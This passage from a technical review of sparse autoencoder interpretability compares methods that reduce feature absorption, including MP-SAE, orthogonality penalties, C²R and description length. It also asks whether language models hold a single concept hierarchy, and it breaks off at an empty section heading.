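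Luo and colleagues tested how much the shape of the feature forest matters. The number of mismatches between parents and children was 21.3 with their usual settings. It rose to 22.8 when each parent could have at most two children, to 24.0 when every latent had to have a parent, and to 24.2 when the links stayed fixed after an early stage of training. Removing the loss that ties parents to children raised it to 29.7. On this measure, the flexible shape is better, but the loss matters more than the exact shape. Luo and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatches come from the limits of their method or from activations that are not hierarchical.

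## The case for changing how latents are chosen and counted

A tree protects a parent's latent only from the children linked to it, and the right links are hard to find. Several proposals don't use links and instead change how the encoder selects latents, how similar their decoder directions may be, or the penalty for an active latent.

### Selecting latents one at a time

A standard encoder computes all its activations at once. Costa and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replaced it with matching pursuit, an older signal-processing algorithm that selects latents one after another. Their design, MP-SAE, starts with the whole activation as the remainder, $r_0 = x$, and then repeats three steps:

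$$j = \arg\max_i\, (d_i \cdot r_t), \qquad z_j \leftarrow z_j + d_j \cdot r_t, \qquad r_{t+1} = r_t - (d_j \cdot r_t)\, d_j .$$

Each round finds the latent whose decoder direction best matches the remainder, adds the size of the match to that latent's activation, and subtracts its contribution from the remainder. After $T$ rounds, at most $T$ latents are active. The decoder directions have unit length and are also used for encoding, so there are no separate encoder weights. The squared length of the remainder cannot rise from one round to the next, and its value after the last round is the reconstruction error.

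The design assumes that networks store hierarchies with directions that are perpendicular across levels ($d_i \cdot d_j = 0$) but may overlap within a level. Costa and colleagues call this conditional orthogonality. For example, the part of "corgi" that is specific to corgis would be perpendicular to "dog" but might resemble the part specific to another breed. After the algorithm subtracts "dog", only what distinguishes this dog from others would remain, and the next round would compare the breeds without their shared component.

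Each new remainder is perpendicular to the direction just subtracted, but not necessarily to earlier ones. A related algorithm, orthogonal matching pursuit, corrects this by readjusting all the selected latents after every round. Costa and colleagues kept the simpler version because they found the remainder usually stayed nearly perpendicular to all the earlier directions.

However, the algorithm does not select latents by generality. It selects a general latent before a specific one only if the general one matches the remainder better, which depends on the strengths of the two features and on the other latents in the dictionary.

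### Greedy selection and absorbing latents

Suppose an input contains a parent with strength 1 and the part specific to its child with strength 0.8, so that $x = w_1 + 0.8\,w_2$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are perpendicular as before. If the dictionary has separate latents for $w_1$ and $w_2$, the algorithm selects the parent and then the child, as intended. If the child's latent has absorbed the parent and points along $(w_1 + w_2)/\sqrt{2}$, its match is $1.8/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.27$. This exceeds the parent's match of 1, so the algorithm selects the absorbing latent first.

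| Squared error on this input | Separate latents | Parent's latent and absorbing latent |
|---|---|---|
| After one round | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| After two rounds | 0 | 0.01 |

When there are few rounds, training should therefore favour absorption, as it does under TopK. With a second round, separate latents are slightly better. The absorbing latent adds equal amounts of both features, which is too much of the child, and the second round corrects only the parent. A standard autoencoder can avoid this error by firing the parent's latent at 0.2 and the absorbing latent at 1.13. So matching pursuit gives some protection against absorption that TopK lacks, but only when the features' relative strengths vary and extra rounds are available. If both strengths were always 1, the absorbing latent would reconstruct the input perfectly in one round.

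### Results for MP-SAE

Costa and colleagues tested the design on artificial data with 20 features. Eleven were top-level, and three of these had three children each. The ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders showed absorption. A Matryoshka autoencoder separated parents from children but gave siblings decoder directions with negative cosines, which the true features did not have. MP-SAE recovered both the parent-child and sibling relationships when siblings overlapped a little or moderately, but it recovered both less well when they overlapped more.

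The main experiments on real activations used four image models. For a given number of active latents, MP-SAE explained more of the variance than the other designs. Its decoder directions overlapped more across the whole dictionary than those of standard autoencoders, but the directions of latents active together on an input overlapped less. Costa and colleagues interpret this as a sign of conditional orthogonality. However, the algorithm subtracts each selected direction before selecting the next, so it would tend to avoid similar directions whatever the latents meant.

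A test on CLIP gives more direct evidence about what the latents mean. CLIP places images and captions in a shared space, but most latents in standard autoencoders responded to only one of the two. Many MP-SAE latents responded to both. Costa and colleagues suggest that once the algorithm has subtracted what is specific to images or captions, the remainder contains more of what they share. If so, the algorithm captures specific features before general ones in this case.

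In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark of artificial activations, MP-SAE reconstructed the activations well but did not learn the true features. Parent and child directions in these data are nearly perpendicular, so the assumption behind MP-SAE approximately holds. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the more flexible encoder exploits noise from superposition. Because the features' directions overlap, subtracting one feature slightly disturbs many others, and later rounds can reduce the error by matching these disturbances instead of features that are present. They add that MP-SAEs trained on language models also reconstruct well but score poorly on SAEBench.

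This weakens the case from the image models, where better reconstruction was a main result. Costa and colleagues say they intended MP-SAE as a way to test what autoencoders miss when they are built on the assumption that every feature is linearly accessible, not as a superior architecture.

### Penalising similar decoder directions

If parent and child directions really are perpendicular, the loss can ask for this directly. In the toy model, full absorption gives the two latents' decoder directions a cosine of 0.71, while the true features have a cosine of zero. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, therefore added a penalty on similar decoder directions to a BatchTopK autoencoder:

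$$\frac{\gamma}{M} \sum_i \Big( \max_{j \ne i}\, \cos(d_i, d_j) \Big)^2, \qquad \gamma = 0.25 .$$

For each latent, the penalty counts only its similarity to the most similar other latent. To save computation, each training step randomly divides the dictionary into blocks of 8,192 latents and compares latents only within a block. The penalty does not use activations or change the limit on active latents. It can therefore discourage absorption, but it does not remove the cause, which is that absorption lets the autoencoder use fewer active latents.

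Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 65,536 latents. The table gives their results for layer 20 of two language models at an L0 of 70.

| Model and measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | OrtSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B: absorption | 22.0% | 1.5% | 9.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B: variance explained | 84.3% | 81.1% | 83.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B: mean cosine with the nearest latent | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
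| Llama-3-8B: absorption | 14.8% | 2.2% | 7.0% |
| Llama-3-8B: variance explained | 76.9% | 72.2% | 76.2% |
| Llama-3-8B: mean cosine with the nearest latent | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

The penalty more than halved absorption and reduced variance explained by less than one percentage point. Matryoshka autoencoders had much less absorption but lost three to five points of variance explained. OrtSAE's decoder directions were also harder for a meta-autoencoder to rebuild from shared parts. Absorption is a better test than that result or the lower cosines, which are weak evidence by themselves because the penalty pushes the directions apart by design.

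It is less clear why absorption fell. In the Gemma Scope autoencoders, most absorbing latents had a cosine of only 0.05 to 0.15 with the letter's probe. OrtSAE leaves a similar overlap between nearest neighbours on average, so its penalty should have little effect on overlaps this small. The toy explanation, which involves a much larger cosine of 0.71, is therefore probably incomplete.

One of Korznikov and colleagues' examples does resemble the toy model. A BatchTopK latent that fired only on the token "Queen" was close to a weighted sum of two OrtSAE latents, one for "Queen" and one for royal titles in general. They also report that 9% of OrtSAE latents had no counterpart in the BatchTopK dictionary, while 1.5% of BatchTopK latents had none in the OrtSAE dictionary. Some of the unmatched OrtSAE latents may be unused rather than new. In a later replication by another group, 4.6% of OrtSAE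 latents never fired, compared with 0.06% for BatchTopK.

Other penalties define similarity differently. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) penalises the squared dot product of every pair of decoder directions in a TopK autoencoder, so negative overlaps count as well as positive ones. *MetaSAEs* (2026) trains a meta-autoencoder alongside the main one and penalises any decoder direction that the meta-autoencoder can rebuild from a few shared parts. This could catch mixtures that a pairwise penalty would barely penalise. For example, a direction that combines five perpendicular features equally has a cosine of only 0.45 with each of them, but a sum of five parts rebuilds it exactly.

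All of these penalties can do harm if the model's own features overlap. Conditional orthogonality allows sibling features to overlap, but a uniform penalty on similarity discourages it. If two dog breeds share the direction for "dog", it makes sense to move that component into its own latent. But if their breed-specific parts are also similar in the model, pushing them apart makes the dictionary less accurate.

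### Comparing activations across inputs

*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes both absorption and splitting to the usual objectives, which score each input separately. The loss therefore does not favour using the same latent for a concept on every input. With splitting, for example, a general concept such as mathematics may have one latent in texts about algebra and another in texts about geometry.

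Their regulariser, C²R (cross-sample consistency regularization), therefore depends on each latent's activations over a whole batch:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \rho_i^2 \Big( \lVert Z_i \rVert_2 + \lVert Z_{j(i)} \rVert_2 \Big).$$

Here $Z_i$ is the list of latent $i$'s activations on all inputs in the batch, $j(i)$ is the latent whose decoder direction is most similar to latent $i$'s, and $\rho_i$ is the cosine between the two directions, or zero if that cosine is negative.

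The effect of the batch norms is easiest to see with Chanin and colleagues' toy frequencies. Of 100 inputs, 25 contain the parent, and five of those also contain the child. All features have strength 1.

| Total over 100 inputs | No absorption | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| l1 penalty | $25 + 5 = 30$ | $20 + 5\sqrt{2} \approx 27.1$ |
| Sum of the two batch norms | $\sqrt{25} + \sqrt{5} \approx 7.24$ | $\sqrt{20} + \sqrt{10} \approx 7.63$ |

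Absorption lowers the l1 penalty but raises the sum of the latents' norms over the batch. A latent's norm grows more slowly than its number of firings, so removing five firings from a latent with 25 lowers the sum by only 0.53, while raising the activations of the rarer child's latent adds 0.93.

The sum of norms is not lowest at zero absorption, though. If the child's latent takes over a fraction $\alpha$ of the parent's direction, the minimum lies at

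$$\alpha^* = \frac{1}{1 + \sqrt{A/B}},$$

where $A$ is the sum of the parent's squared activations on inputs without the child, and $B$ is the sum of the child's squared activations. (The main text of the paper prints the 1 inside the square root, but the derivation in the appendix has it outside.) In the toy data, $A/B = 20/5$, so $\alpha^* = 1/3$. Across the absorbing pairs that Jin and colleagues examined in trained autoencoders, the median ratio was about 82, which gives $\alpha^* \approx 0.10$. In 88.1% of the pairs, $\alpha$ was at or above this kind of threshold, so lowering the norms would reduce absorption. In the others it would increase absorption slightly, though Jin and colleagues describe these as cases with little absorption to begin with.

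The weight $\rho_i^2$ changes the result again, because separate latents for perpendicular features have a cosine of zero, which makes the term for this pair zero. At $\alpha = 1/3$ the weighted sum is 0.71, and with full absorption it is 3.8. The complete regulariser therefore favours separate latents, but this preference comes from the penalty on similar directions, which it shares with OrtSAE. Without the weight, training also pushes unrelated latents to merge. When an ablation removed the weight, a score for how well reconstruction preserves the language model's predictions fell from 0.96 to 0.84.

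Jin and colleagues compared four designs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100. The table gives averages over five training runs, with 95% confidence intervals for absorption and splitting.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | OrtSAE | C²R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | 19.1% ± 2.4 | 3.6% ± 0.7 | 8.2% ± 2.0 | 6.6% ± 1.9 |
| Latents per first letter | 1.10 ± 0.07 | 1.07 ± 0.04 | 1.06 ± 0.02 | 1.04 ± 0.02 |
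| Cosine with the nearest latent | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Prediction score | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.962 | 0.963 |

C²R reduced absorption by about two thirds compared with BatchTopK. In discussing these runs, Jin and colleagues credit C²R with the lowest absorption, but the Matryoshka autoencoder's was lower. They acknowledge this elsewhere and treat Matryoshka separately because its reconstruction is weaker, though the two methods differ by only 0.003 on the paper's own prediction score. The evidence on splitting is weak, since the difference between 1.10 and 1.04 latents per letter is fewer than two latents over the whole alphabet.

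Comparing C²R with OrtSAE helps test whether looking across inputs adds anything to separating the decoder directions. In the five runs above, their intervals for absorption overlap. In every other setting that Jin and colleagues report, including a later layer, different training text and two models with eight billion parameters, C²R had less absorption than OrtSAE and lower cosines between neighbouring latents. In Llama-3-8B, for example, absorption was 4.1% against 9.8%, and the cosine was 0.08 against 0.12. Jin and colleagues chose the strongest regularisation that did not harm reconstruction, so C²R may simply have pushed the decoder directions harder towards being perpendicular. Tuning OrtSAE until its cosines matched C²R's would test whether looking across inputs also reduces absorption.

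Absorption rates also differ widely between the larger models. At the same layer number and L0, an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder had an absorption rate of 14.7% on Llama-3-8B and 0.7% on Qwen3-8B. Jin and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it suggests that the rates for Gemma-2-2B may not be typical.

### Autoencoders as compressors

The methods above add terms to the loss or change the encoder, but they still count active latents in the usual way. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) question this count and propose judging an autoencoder by its description length, the number of bits needed to send its activations to someone who has the decoder. Among autoencoders with the same reconstruction error, the best is the one that needs the fewest bits.

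A simple upper bound on the bits per input is

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 M),$$

where $B$ is the number of bits for each activation's size and $\log_2 M$ is the number needed to identify the latent. Activating fewer latents saves bits, but a wider dictionary makes each one more expensive to identify. For a public GPT-2 autoencoder with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per activation, the bound is about 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 original numbers would take 5,376. At the opposite extreme, a dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens has an L0 of 1 and needs about 2,006 bits. (The paper gives 13,993, apparently because it multiplies the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them.) Maximum sparsity is therefore not the best compression.

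Ayonrinde and colleagues found a similar balance on pictures of handwritten digits. Among autoencoders with equal error, the very sparse ones learned latents that looked like whole digits, and the densest learned small fragments. An autoencoder of intermediate sparsity gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes.

For two dictionaries of the same width, though, this bound is just L0 times a constant, so it favours absorption exactly as an L0 penalty does. A finer measure takes into account how often each latent fires. A latent that fires with probability $p$ costs, on average,

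$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per input to report as on or off. Rare latents are cheap, and the cost is highest at $p = 1/2$.

Penalising bits corrects one failure of a flat penalty, the merging of independent features. Suppose "red" and "triangle" occur independently, each on 20% of inputs. Two separate latents need $2H(0.2) \approx 1.44$ bits. Three mutually exclusive latents, for "red only", "triangle only" and "red triangle", have a lower L0 (0.36 against 0.40) but need 1.51 bits. If the two features instead occurred together on 15% of inputs, the three latents would need only 1.18 bits. The penalty would then favour a latent for the combination, which Ayonrinde and colleagues regard as justified when the combination is common enough.

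### Parent and child in bits

Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider a hierarchy with "animal" as the parent and "bird" as the child. They argue that description length favours separate latents for the two concepts, but sparsity never does. The toy frequencies of 0.25 for the parent and 0.05 for the child show what this argument depends on.

With one latent per feature, coding each latent independently takes $H(0.25) + H(0.05) \approx 1.10$ bits. With full absorption, the parent's latent fires on only 20% of inputs, and the total falls to $H(0.20) + H(0.05) \approx 1.01$ bits. Independent coding therefore favours absorption, as the l1 and L0 penalties do.

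The receiver could also use the fact that a bird is always an animal. A joint code first reports whether there is an animal and mentions birds only if there is one:

$$H(0.25) + 0.25\,H(0.20) \approx 0.99 \text{ bits}.$$

This is the figure that Ayonrinde and colleagues compare with the 1.01 bits for the absorbed latents, and they show that it is lower for any frequencies of parent and child. But the comparison gives only one of the two dictionaries the benefit of a joint code. The absorbed latents depend on each other too, since they never fire together. A code that reports the "other animal" latent first, and the bird latent only when the first is off, costs

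$$H(0.20) + 0.80\,H(0.0625) \approx 0.99 \text{ bits}.$$

| Dictionary | Each latent coded independently | Latents coded jointly |
|---|---|---|
| One latent per feature | 1.10 bits | 0.99 bits |
| Full absorption | 1.01 bits | 0.99 bits |

Both dictionaries must have the same joint code length because they distinguish the same three cases: a bird (5% of inputs), another animal (20%) or neither (75%). The length of an ideal code depends only on these frequencies, not on how the latents divide the cases between them. The decoder adds no difference, because both dictionaries contain two directions.

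Independent coding takes more bits than joint coding whenever latents depend on each other, and the number of extra bits measures how strong that dependence is. The difference is 0.11 bits for the true features and 0.02 for the absorbed latents, because two rare latents that never fire together are close to independent. Independent coding therefore favors removing the dependence between parent and child, and absorption is one way to do that. The advantage of absorption grows with the number of children. If the parent had four mutually exclusive children, each with a frequency of 0.05, independent coding would take 1.96 bits for the true features and 1.43 for the absorbed latents, while joint coding would take 1.39 for both.

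Under independent coding, absorption does not shorten the code at every parent frequency. If the parent is present on more than half of all inputs, making its latent fire less often can bring its firing probability closer to $p = 1/2$ and lengthen the code. For example, when the parent has frequency 0.8 and the child 0.2, the true features have the shorter code. Few of the concepts researchers look for are that common.

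Varying feature strengths can also break the tie between absorbed and separate latents under joint coding. If the parent's strength varies independently of the child's, a single absorbing latent cannot encode both strengths, so the absorbed dictionary either reconstructs worse or has to activate the parent's latent as well. This favours separate latents for their accuracy, but it does not help with features such as first letters, which are either present or absent.

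So compression gives no reason to prefer the true features in the basic case. Ayonrinde and colleagues also require independent additivity, which means that someone should be able to understand each latent without considering the others. But by their definition, any autoencoder with a linear decoder satisfies this requirement, including one with absorption.

A stronger reason is that their calculation leaves out the words needed to describe each latent. They treat the bits for the activations as the explanation, while noting that putting each latent's meaning into words would be a further step. In the true dictionary, the description of the parent's latent is "starts with S". After absorption, an accurate description has to add "except in 'short'" and every other exception, and a letter can have dozens. Counting the words would favour the true features, but only because people already have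 a short name for the parent. Where they have none, the case for a separate latent would have to rest on evidence that the language model uses the parent's direction in the same way with and without the child.

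## Do language models contain one hierarchy to recover?

Most of the remedies above treat it as an error when a parent's latent does not activate on a child. This misdescribes the language model only if the model itself represents the parent when the child is present. Some researchers find that language models represent parents and children as separate directions. Others doubt that any single dictionary is correct, in which case a dictionary with absorption may be one of several accurate descriptions of the model.

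### Parents as directions and children as offsets

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) make the most developed case for a hierarchy in the model. They study the unembedding vectors, one per token, which the model compares with its final activation to score each token as a candidate for the next word.

Their argument starts from what a concept's direction should do. Moving an activation from "bird" towards "fish" should change which animal the model writes about, but not the probability that it writes about an animal at all. If $\ell_w$ is the vector for concept $w$, this leads to

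$$\ell_{\text{bird}} = \ell_{\text{animal}} + o_{\text{bird}}, \qquad \ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot o_{\text{bird}} = 0 .$$

The child's vector is the parent's vector plus an offset, which is perpendicular to the parent's vector after whitening, a rescaling that makes the vocabulary vary equally in every direction. A simple category such as {mammal, bird, fish, reptile} forms a simplex, the general version of a triangle or tetrahedron. Park and colleagues report that nested categories combine such simplices at right angles.

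It follows that $\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot \ell_{\text{bird}} = \ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot \ell_{\text{animal}}$, so a readout along the "animal" direction is as strong for birds as for animals in general. If the geometry holds, the model's representation of birds contains the "animal" component even when absorption keeps the "animal" latent from activating on birds.

However, absorbed decoder directions are compatible with this geometry. The vector for "bird" already includes "animal", as does the decoder direction of a "bird" latent that has absorbed "animal". In a dictionary without absorption, the "bird" latent's decoder direction is the offset between the two vectors. Either can reasonably be called the direction for "bird", and the disagreement is about when the "animal" latent should activate.

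### What the WordNet test measures

Park and colleagues estimated vectors for 957 WordNet concepts in Gemma, and a later version of the paper added LLaMA-3. In one of their tests, the cosine between $\ell_{\text{child}} - \ell_{\text{parent}}$ and $\ell_{\text{parent}}$ should be near zero. Nava and Wyart (2026) repeated this test on Gemma 2B in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. The cosines clustered near zero for true parent-child pairs but were far from zero for pairs with shuffled parents.

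In a space of 2,048 dimensions, the size of Gemma 2B's vectors, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. This near-orthogonality alone is not enough to pass the test, because if parent and child were unrelated vectors of equal length, subtracting the parent from the child would leave a vector with a cosine of $-0.71$ with the parent.

But the word lists are nested, and this can produce the result without any hierarchy in the model. Suppose each word has an independent random vector of length 1, and each concept's vector is the average over its words. The parent has $N$ words, and the child has $n$ of them. Because different words' vectors are nearly perpendicular, only the shared words contribute to the product of the two averages:

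$$\ell_{\text{child}} \cdot \ell_{\text{parent}} \approx \frac{n}{nN} = \frac{1}{N}, \qquad \ell_{\text{parent}} \cdot \ell_{\text{parent}} \approx \frac{1}{N} .$$

The difference between child and parent is therefore almost perpendicular to the parent, even though the words' vectors are pure noise. Estimating each concept from a separate random 70% of its words, as both papers do, barely changes this. If the parent has ten times as many words as the child, the expected cosine between the difference and the parent is about $-0.10$. With an unrelated parent of the same size, it is about $-0.30$. Shuffling the parents breaks up the nested lists as well as the hierarchy, so a better control would use nested lists of random words.

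Park and colleagues' estimator is more elaborate than a plain average, so this calculation does not reproduce their test. But it is consistent with the main objection in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a forum post that challenges their paper. The post reports that the perpendicular directions and simplex-like shapes occur "practically everywhere, even at places they should not". However, random vectors would fail a test on new words, because the vector of a bird left out of the average would have almost no component along $\ell_{\text{bird}}$.

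### Hierarchy from word counts

Nava and Wyart have better evidence that the hierarchy in the word vectors is real, though they explain it differently from Park and colleagues. They find that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. In their fit for a taxonomy of organisms, a normalised measure of co-occurrence falls to about 29% of its value with each additional step through the tree.

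Word2vec, an older method for learning word vectors, essentially factorises a matrix of how often words occur together. Nava and Wyart prove that if co-occurrence depends only on the distance between words in a regular tree, and falls as that distance grows, the main axes of variation among the vectors follow the tree from coarse to fine. In a tree of living things, for example, the first axis separates no branches, the second separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

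They tested this on many sampled trees of 15 words each, comparing the leading axes of the actual vectors with those the theory predicts. Both word2vec vectors and Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors matched the predictions much better with the original word assignments than with random ones. Nested averages cannot explain this match, because the comparison uses the individual words' vectors.

Nava and Wyart conclude that pairwise word statistics are enough to produce the geometry, so it need not come from any mechanism specific to hierarchies. A model could still use a direction that arose as a by-product of these statistics, but measuring angles cannot show whether it does.

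The test also does not show that there is only one hierarchy. Before looking for trees, Nava and Wyart left out ambiguous words and kept a single parent for each word that had several in WordNet.

These results are also only weak evidence about autoencoders. Autoencoders usually work on activations from the middle of a model, where context affects the meaning of a word, while unembedding vectors are fixed for each token. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that Park and colleagues' method cannot handle names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", and therefore studies hierarchies across the intermediate layers. According to Nava and Wyart's summary, it finds that a linear transformation can predict a general concept's representation from that of a more specific one. This shows that the relation is regular, but not that the model stores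 the general concept as a separate component.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

The case against a single correct dictionary comes from comparing autoencoders of different widths. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They trained eight autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on layer 8 of GPT-2 small to test whether larger dictionaries approach such a set.

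Leask and colleagues' first method, stitching, inserts a latent from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they classed a latent as new if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder direction in the smaller dictionary.

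By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary (about 43%) were new compared with the 768-latent dictionary. Inserting all of them into the smaller autoencoder cut its squared error by almost 10%. One of the new latents fired on the phrase "make sure". Its closest match in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3, and the smaller autoencoder reconstructed the phrase poorly.

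The remaining 879 latents overlapped with the smaller dictionary. Some were narrower versions of a single latent, as in ordinary feature splitting. Others resembled several of its latents, which suggests that they combine concepts.

Stitching shows that small dictionaries are incomplete. This is consistent with a true hierarchy, because a larger dictionary could recover more of it. Two autoencoders of the same width also learned similar latents, with 94% having a counterpart above the 0.7 threshold. Width therefore matters more here than random variation in training.

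The second method bears more directly on whether latents are basic units. Leask and colleagues trained a meta-autoencoder, the same tool that later work applied to Matryoshka dictionaries, on the decoder directions of the autoencoder with 49,152 latents. It had 2,304 latents of its own and used about four to rebuild each direction. The parts it found are often readable:

| Latent in the large dictionary | Some of its parts |
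|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, words beginning with "E" |
| Rugby | Sports, Ireland, sports leagues, words beginning with "R" |
| Android | Mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

To check the interpretations, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the latent's own description from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary autoencoder of similar width, and replacing the parts with those latents' directions made the reconstruction only slightly worse. So the latents of a large dictionary are to a considerable extent combinations of those in a small one.

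These parts do not form a tree, because "Einstein" would need to come under scientists, Germany and a letter of the alphabet, and none of these contains the others. The decomposition is not final either. It explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and some of the rest is presumably specific to Einstein. The meta-autoencoder also has a chosen width and a limit on active latents, so it could merge or absorb concepts like any other autoencoder.

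Leask and colleagues attribute the combined latents to the sparsity penalty. If they are right, the combinations are a product of training and not the model's own units, which is consistent with the case against the penalty. Their experiments therefore count against the idea that a wide enough autoencoder finds canonical units, but leave open whether the model has any. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether it does. For now, they advise researchers to choose the width that suits the task. When they used single latents as classifiers on eight data sets, the effect of width on accuracy varied by data set.

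### Absorption as a description

If there is no canonical dictionary, it is harder to call absorption a mistake. In the toy model, the absorbed code reconstructs every input and uses fewer active latents. It also loses no information, because anyone who knows that the latent for "short" includes "starts with S" can work out when the parent is present.

The weights even preserve the relation between the two concepts. Under full absorption in the toy model, before any rescaling of the decoder directions, the parent's latent has encoder $e_1 = w_1 - w_2$ and decoder $d_1 = w_1$. The child's latent has $e_2 = w_2$ and $d_2 = w_1 + w_2$. Subtracting gives

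$$d_2 - e_2 = w_1 = d_1, \qquad d_1 - e_1 = w_2 = e_2 .$$

Subtracting the child's encoder from its decoder gives exactly the parent's *decoder* direction, while the same subtraction for the parent gives the child's *encoder* direction. Because of this asymmetry, we can tell which latent is the parent without looking at the inputs. In a dictionary with one perpendicular latent per feature, both differences are zero, and the weights contain no information about the hierarchy.

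In a real model the pattern would be less clear, because an encoder also has to correct for interference between overlapping features. The encoder of a parent with dozens of absorbing children would also combine the corrections for all of them. Cao and colleagues, who designed the gated Tree SAE, also found that a child's encoder has a low cosine with its parent's decoder whether or not the two concepts are related, so a low cosine alone cannot identify genuine pairs.

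One reply to this defence is that absorption makes a latent's label misleading, whatever the true units are. If a latent for female names doesn't fire on "Lily" because a narrower latent fires instead, anyone who knows only the first latent's label will still expect it to fire on that name. That prediction is wrong even if the language model has no single direction for female names.

Defenders of the absorbed code can answer that the latent's label is wrong, not the latent itself. That is fair if the reader has the full list of exceptions, but a reader cannot get that list from the latent's strongest examples. This limits how people can use the dictionary. It does not show that the dictionary misrepresents the model.

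### Hierarchies in trained autoencoders

If a model has one clear hierarchy, different autoencoders trained on it should recover roughly the same one. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* allows a partial check by comparing six autoencoder designs on image representations from CLIP, DINOv2 (an image model trained without captions) and Gemma-4 E2B.

The audit first sets out what a good hierarchy requires and gives each requirement a measure:

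| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| Each latent has a coherent meaning | Similarity of the images on which it fires |
| Children are more specific than parents | Share of pairs in which the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
| Siblings belong together | Similarity between the children's typical images |
| A child implies its parent | How often the parent fires when the child does |
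| The parent is at least as strong as the child | How often its activation is at least as large when both fire |
| Parents usually appear in a specific form | How often at least one child fires when the parent does |
| Parent and child vary together | Rank correlation between the parent's activation and its strongest child's |

On the known categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the child was more specific than the parent in 94% of pairs. The second measure therefore comes close to what people mean by a hierarchy.

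Most of the designs do not specify which latents are parents and which are children, so the audit infers them. It links two latents if the proposed parent is active for at least 90% of the child's activity, then removes very small groups and latents with too many children. It applies this procedure to dictionaries of 6,144 latents, with 64 active per input. H-SAE does not need this step because its links are built in. The table gives the results for CLIP, averaged over three training runs.

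| Design | Latents in the hierarchy | Parents with children | Deepest level | Latents at level 3 or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 3.7 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 168 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested prefixes | 1,012 | 99 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested numbers of active latents | 3,341 | 1,372 | 5.7 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 2.0 | 0 |
| MP-SAE | 0 | 0 | – | – |

Even the plain TopK autoencoder contained sensible groups, in which children were mostly more specific than their parents and resembled one another. But most hierarchies were shallow, and their size varied greatly between autoencoder designs trained on the same representations. The counts were stable across training runs, though the runs could still have found different hierarchies. The audit attributes the difficulty to how autoencoders are trained, not to the representations, because the trends were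 similar for all three image models.

The one deep hierarchy came from the design by Zaigrajew and colleagues, which reconstructs the input several times, each with a different number of active latents. About 1,700 of its latents had a sibling that fired on largely the same images, so some of the depth may consist of near-duplicates. Its good scores for firing together also seem to conflict with the earlier argument that this kind of nesting encourages absorption. But the audited version never used fewer than 64 active latents, and its largest level allowed all 6,144, so absorption would save little.

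H-SAE had the opposite problem. Its gate ensured that a parent fired whenever one of its children did, but the children were usually no more specific than their parents, and many had no recognisable meaning. For example, one parent represented environmental scenes and pollution, but its children had no clear connection to either. The examples from H-SAE on language were readable, but the audited version was much smaller. Each image activated 32 of its 361 top-level latents, so these latents fired on about 9% of images on average, which makes it hard for them to represent specific concepts.

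Some of the hierarchies describe the model better than the world. One parent latent covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables, presumably because CLIP learned from captions in which "pool" can refer to any of them. If CLIP itself groups these together, an autoencoder should reproduce the grouping, and a test against WordNet would wrongly count it as an error. The audit is evidence about images, though, and first letters and other properties of text could behave differently.

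### When one latent covers another

The audit's links depend on activation coverage, the share of a child latent's firings on which the parent also fires. Cao and colleagues call high coverage necessary but not sufficient for a parent-child relation. For example, a latent for time appeared to be the parent of one for political words.

The problem also occurs in a Matryoshka autoencoder, where they found a latent that covered at least 98% of the firings of another latent with an unrelated meaning. In their own trees, the direction of the very frequent latent with no recognisable meaning was close to the main axis of variation in the activations. That direction was among the least similar in the dictionary to the concepts of the ten latents that the frequent latent covered best.

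Coverage is still somewhat informative, because in ordinary TopK autoencoders, pairs with higher coverage were more likely to have decoder directions that both pointed towards the child's concept. The audit removes latents whose children make up at least 5% of the dictionary, which should exclude very frequent ones. This filter would not exclude a latent like the one for time, and the audit reports a parent whose children included birds, plants and pictures of the moon.

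Absorption creates the opposite error, because the two latents in a fully absorbed pair never fire together, so their coverage is zero. Coverage is therefore necessary for a hierarchy of latents but not for a hierarchy of concepts. A search based on coverage can include unrelated pairs and miss the pairs in dispute.

### Interventions on the parent direction

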